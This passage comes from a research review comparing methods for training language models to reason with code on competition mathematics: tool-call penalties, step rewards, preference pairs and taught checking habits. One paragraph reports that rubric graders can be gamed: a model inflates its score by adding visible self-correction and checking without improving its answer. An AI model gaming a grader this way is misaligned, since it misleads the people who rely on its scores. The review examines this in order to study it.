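| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The bare search scores higher in both rows. A proof written entirely by hand would score 1.00, so the penalty can favour a derivation over a search only if the derivation uses no code. The penalty also discourages the model from checking its proof.

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls in their experiments with search engines. When their 7-billion-parameter model used code, its calls per problem fell from 2.1 to 0.7 on the 2024 AIME, and its accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On the 2025 exam, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and accuracy from 26.7% to 23.3%. They conclude that minimising tool calls maximises a model's internal reasoning, and support this with case studies. But their measures, such as accuracy, number of calls, running time and response length, do not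 assess the reasoning itself.

*AdaTIR* criticises the method for a 14.2% relative drop in accuracy on a smaller model, from 23.3% to 20.0%. The difference is one AIME problem out of 30. *AdaTIR*'s own method adjusts the reward to the difficulty of the problem. It gained 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME, or two problems, with 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline.

Other critics focus on how the penalty affects training. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that the minimum number of calls drifts as the model changes, so the standard depends on the model's own behaviour. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early on may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. According to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), a reward tied to the number of calls encourages a model to cut necessary calls along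 with redundant ones.

Agents can also make fewer calls because they reason more before acting. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned at length before acting made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded, and performed better than agents that called tools quickly and often. Forcing a hasty agent to make fewer calls wouldn't necessarily make it reason more carefully.

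### Rewarding the steps

A reward could also depend on the steps of a solution. In the earlier calculation, an extra reward of v for a sound proof changes the rate to p(1 − p)[2(q₁ − q₀) + v]. With the same numbers, any v above 0.08 would make proofs more common. However, it is difficult to decide which solutions should receive the extra reward.

*DeepTool* (2026) rewards each step of a code-assisted mathematical solution by comparing the model's action with a reference action. It does not score the model's reasoning, so that the model can reach the right action in its own way. A guess therefore earns the same reward as a careful derivation if both lead to the same code.

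*The Imitation Game* (2026) takes its step rewards from checkpoints in a program's execution. These rewards raised scores by 5.0 points on general reasoning and 3.8 on mathematics, while a reward from one existing process reward model slightly lowered the mathematics score. Checkpoints suit reasoning that follows an algorithm, because a program can confirm each intermediate value. On the six-integers problem, they could be used to confirm that the bound is 6, but could not be used to check whether the model had justified it.

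The judge model in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to scoring what myopic solutions lack. It rates mathematical reasoning from 0 to 10 on several criteria, including whether the reasoning justifies the answer "without unsupported jumps". A solution with the right answer can still score badly. The ratings serve as training labels for a reward model.

A model trained against a grader may learn to raise its score without improving its argument. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores based on written criteria tend to reward visible effort, such as self-correction and repeated checking, which a model can add without improving its answer. The paper's remedy is to give each step its own reward, which affects only the words in that step. This makes the reward more precise, but the grader still has to detect a missing proof.

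### Teaching habits of checking

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues kept ReTool's reward for the final answer but changed the example solutions used before reinforcement learning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the examples to show four habits: verifying results, abandoning failed approaches (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal (backward chaining). The table gives average accuracy on two AIME exams and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The figure before each arrow is for the ordinary examples, and the figure after it is for the rewritten ones.

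| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.9 → 36.8 | 51.3 → 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 → 35.2 | 44.7 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 → 45.1 | 74.0 → 65.6 |

(They print 51.6 for the first model's average after reinforcement learning with ordinary examples, but its three scores give 51.3.)

The habits helped both Qwen2.5 models and clearly hurt Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B did learn them, since it showed them when tested after training. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest that it did worse because fine-tuning made its responses much shorter and because the rewritten examples led it to use words such as "wait" and "check" less often. These words are more common in stronger models' reasoning.

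Qwen3-8B also had little to gain. Before this training, at least 96% of its responses on another benchmark already included verification, subgoals and backward chaining. Even the ordinary examples lowered its scores on both AIME exams. But fine-tuning on the rewritten examples improved the average accuracy of the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not been through the later stages of training, by about 7% in relative terms. Imitating another model's solutions may therefore overwrite habits that a well-trained model has already developed.

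These habits don't necessarily prevent myopia. A model can extend the search behind the six-integers result to 10,000, which counts as checking but proves nothing about larger n. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues used a judge model to detect the habits, but did not measure whether the resulting solutions justified their answers.

### Where pairs have an advantage

The table compares the main methods. The costs are rough because the models range from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published.

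| Method | Data needed | Main cost | What it optimises | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | None | A few more tokens per problem | Nothing, as there is no training | Accuracy, win rate, miss rate, PRM accuracy |
| Pairs that differ in reasoning, from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | About 600 problems with known answers | Writing and rewriting solutions, then one pass of DPO | Fuller reasoning after code | Accuracy, win rate, miss rate, PRM accuracy |
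| Right and wrong pairs, from Xiong and colleagues | 60,000 problems with known answers | 30 attempts per problem, over three rounds | Right answers over wrong ones | Accuracy |
| Edited examples, from Li and colleagues | 30 solutions edited by hand, then 820 problems | Expert time and repeated sampling | Imitation of short solutions with code | Accuracy, length, purpose of code |
| Answer rewards, from Feng and colleagues | About 2,000 examples, plus problems with known answers | Hundreds of training steps with a live interpreter | Right answers | Accuracy, length, use of code |
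| Call penalty, from Wang and colleagues | Problems with known answers | Reinforcement learning with a live interpreter | Right answers with few calls | Accuracy, number of calls, running time, length |
| Trained habits, from Payoungkhamdee and colleagues | ReTool's examples, rewritten by a stronger model | Rewriting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Imitation, then right answers | Accuracy, habits, length |

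Preference pairs have a clear advantage when two solutions have the same answer and a developer cares which argument is better, because a reward based only on the answer scores both equally. Training on existing pairs also needs no live interpreter and no grader for each new attempt. This matters for large models. Li and colleagues lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter model and used it only on one with 1.5 billion.

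When accuracy is the goal and a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning is probably a better choice than preference optimisation. Feng and colleagues gained 26 points on the 2024 AIME with reinforcement learning, while M-DPO added about 4 points on easier benchmarks, although the models were too different for a fair comparison. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new attempts, so its training data includes its current mistakes. A fixed set of preference pairs becomes outdated as the model changes, which is why Xiong and colleagues collected new pairs each round.

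Preference pairs also help little if the model can't write a sound argument to use as the chosen response. A stronger model could write one, but the trained model would then have to imitate unfamiliar solutions, which gave poor results with Qwen3-8B.

Whether pairs beat ordinary fine-tuning on good arguments is less certain. Xiong and colleagues found that learning from both wrong and right attempts raised accuracy by about 3 points, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned only on the chosen solutions. If that version matched the DPO model on win rate and miss rate, the rejected solutions, with their artificial wording and missing steps, would be unnecessary.
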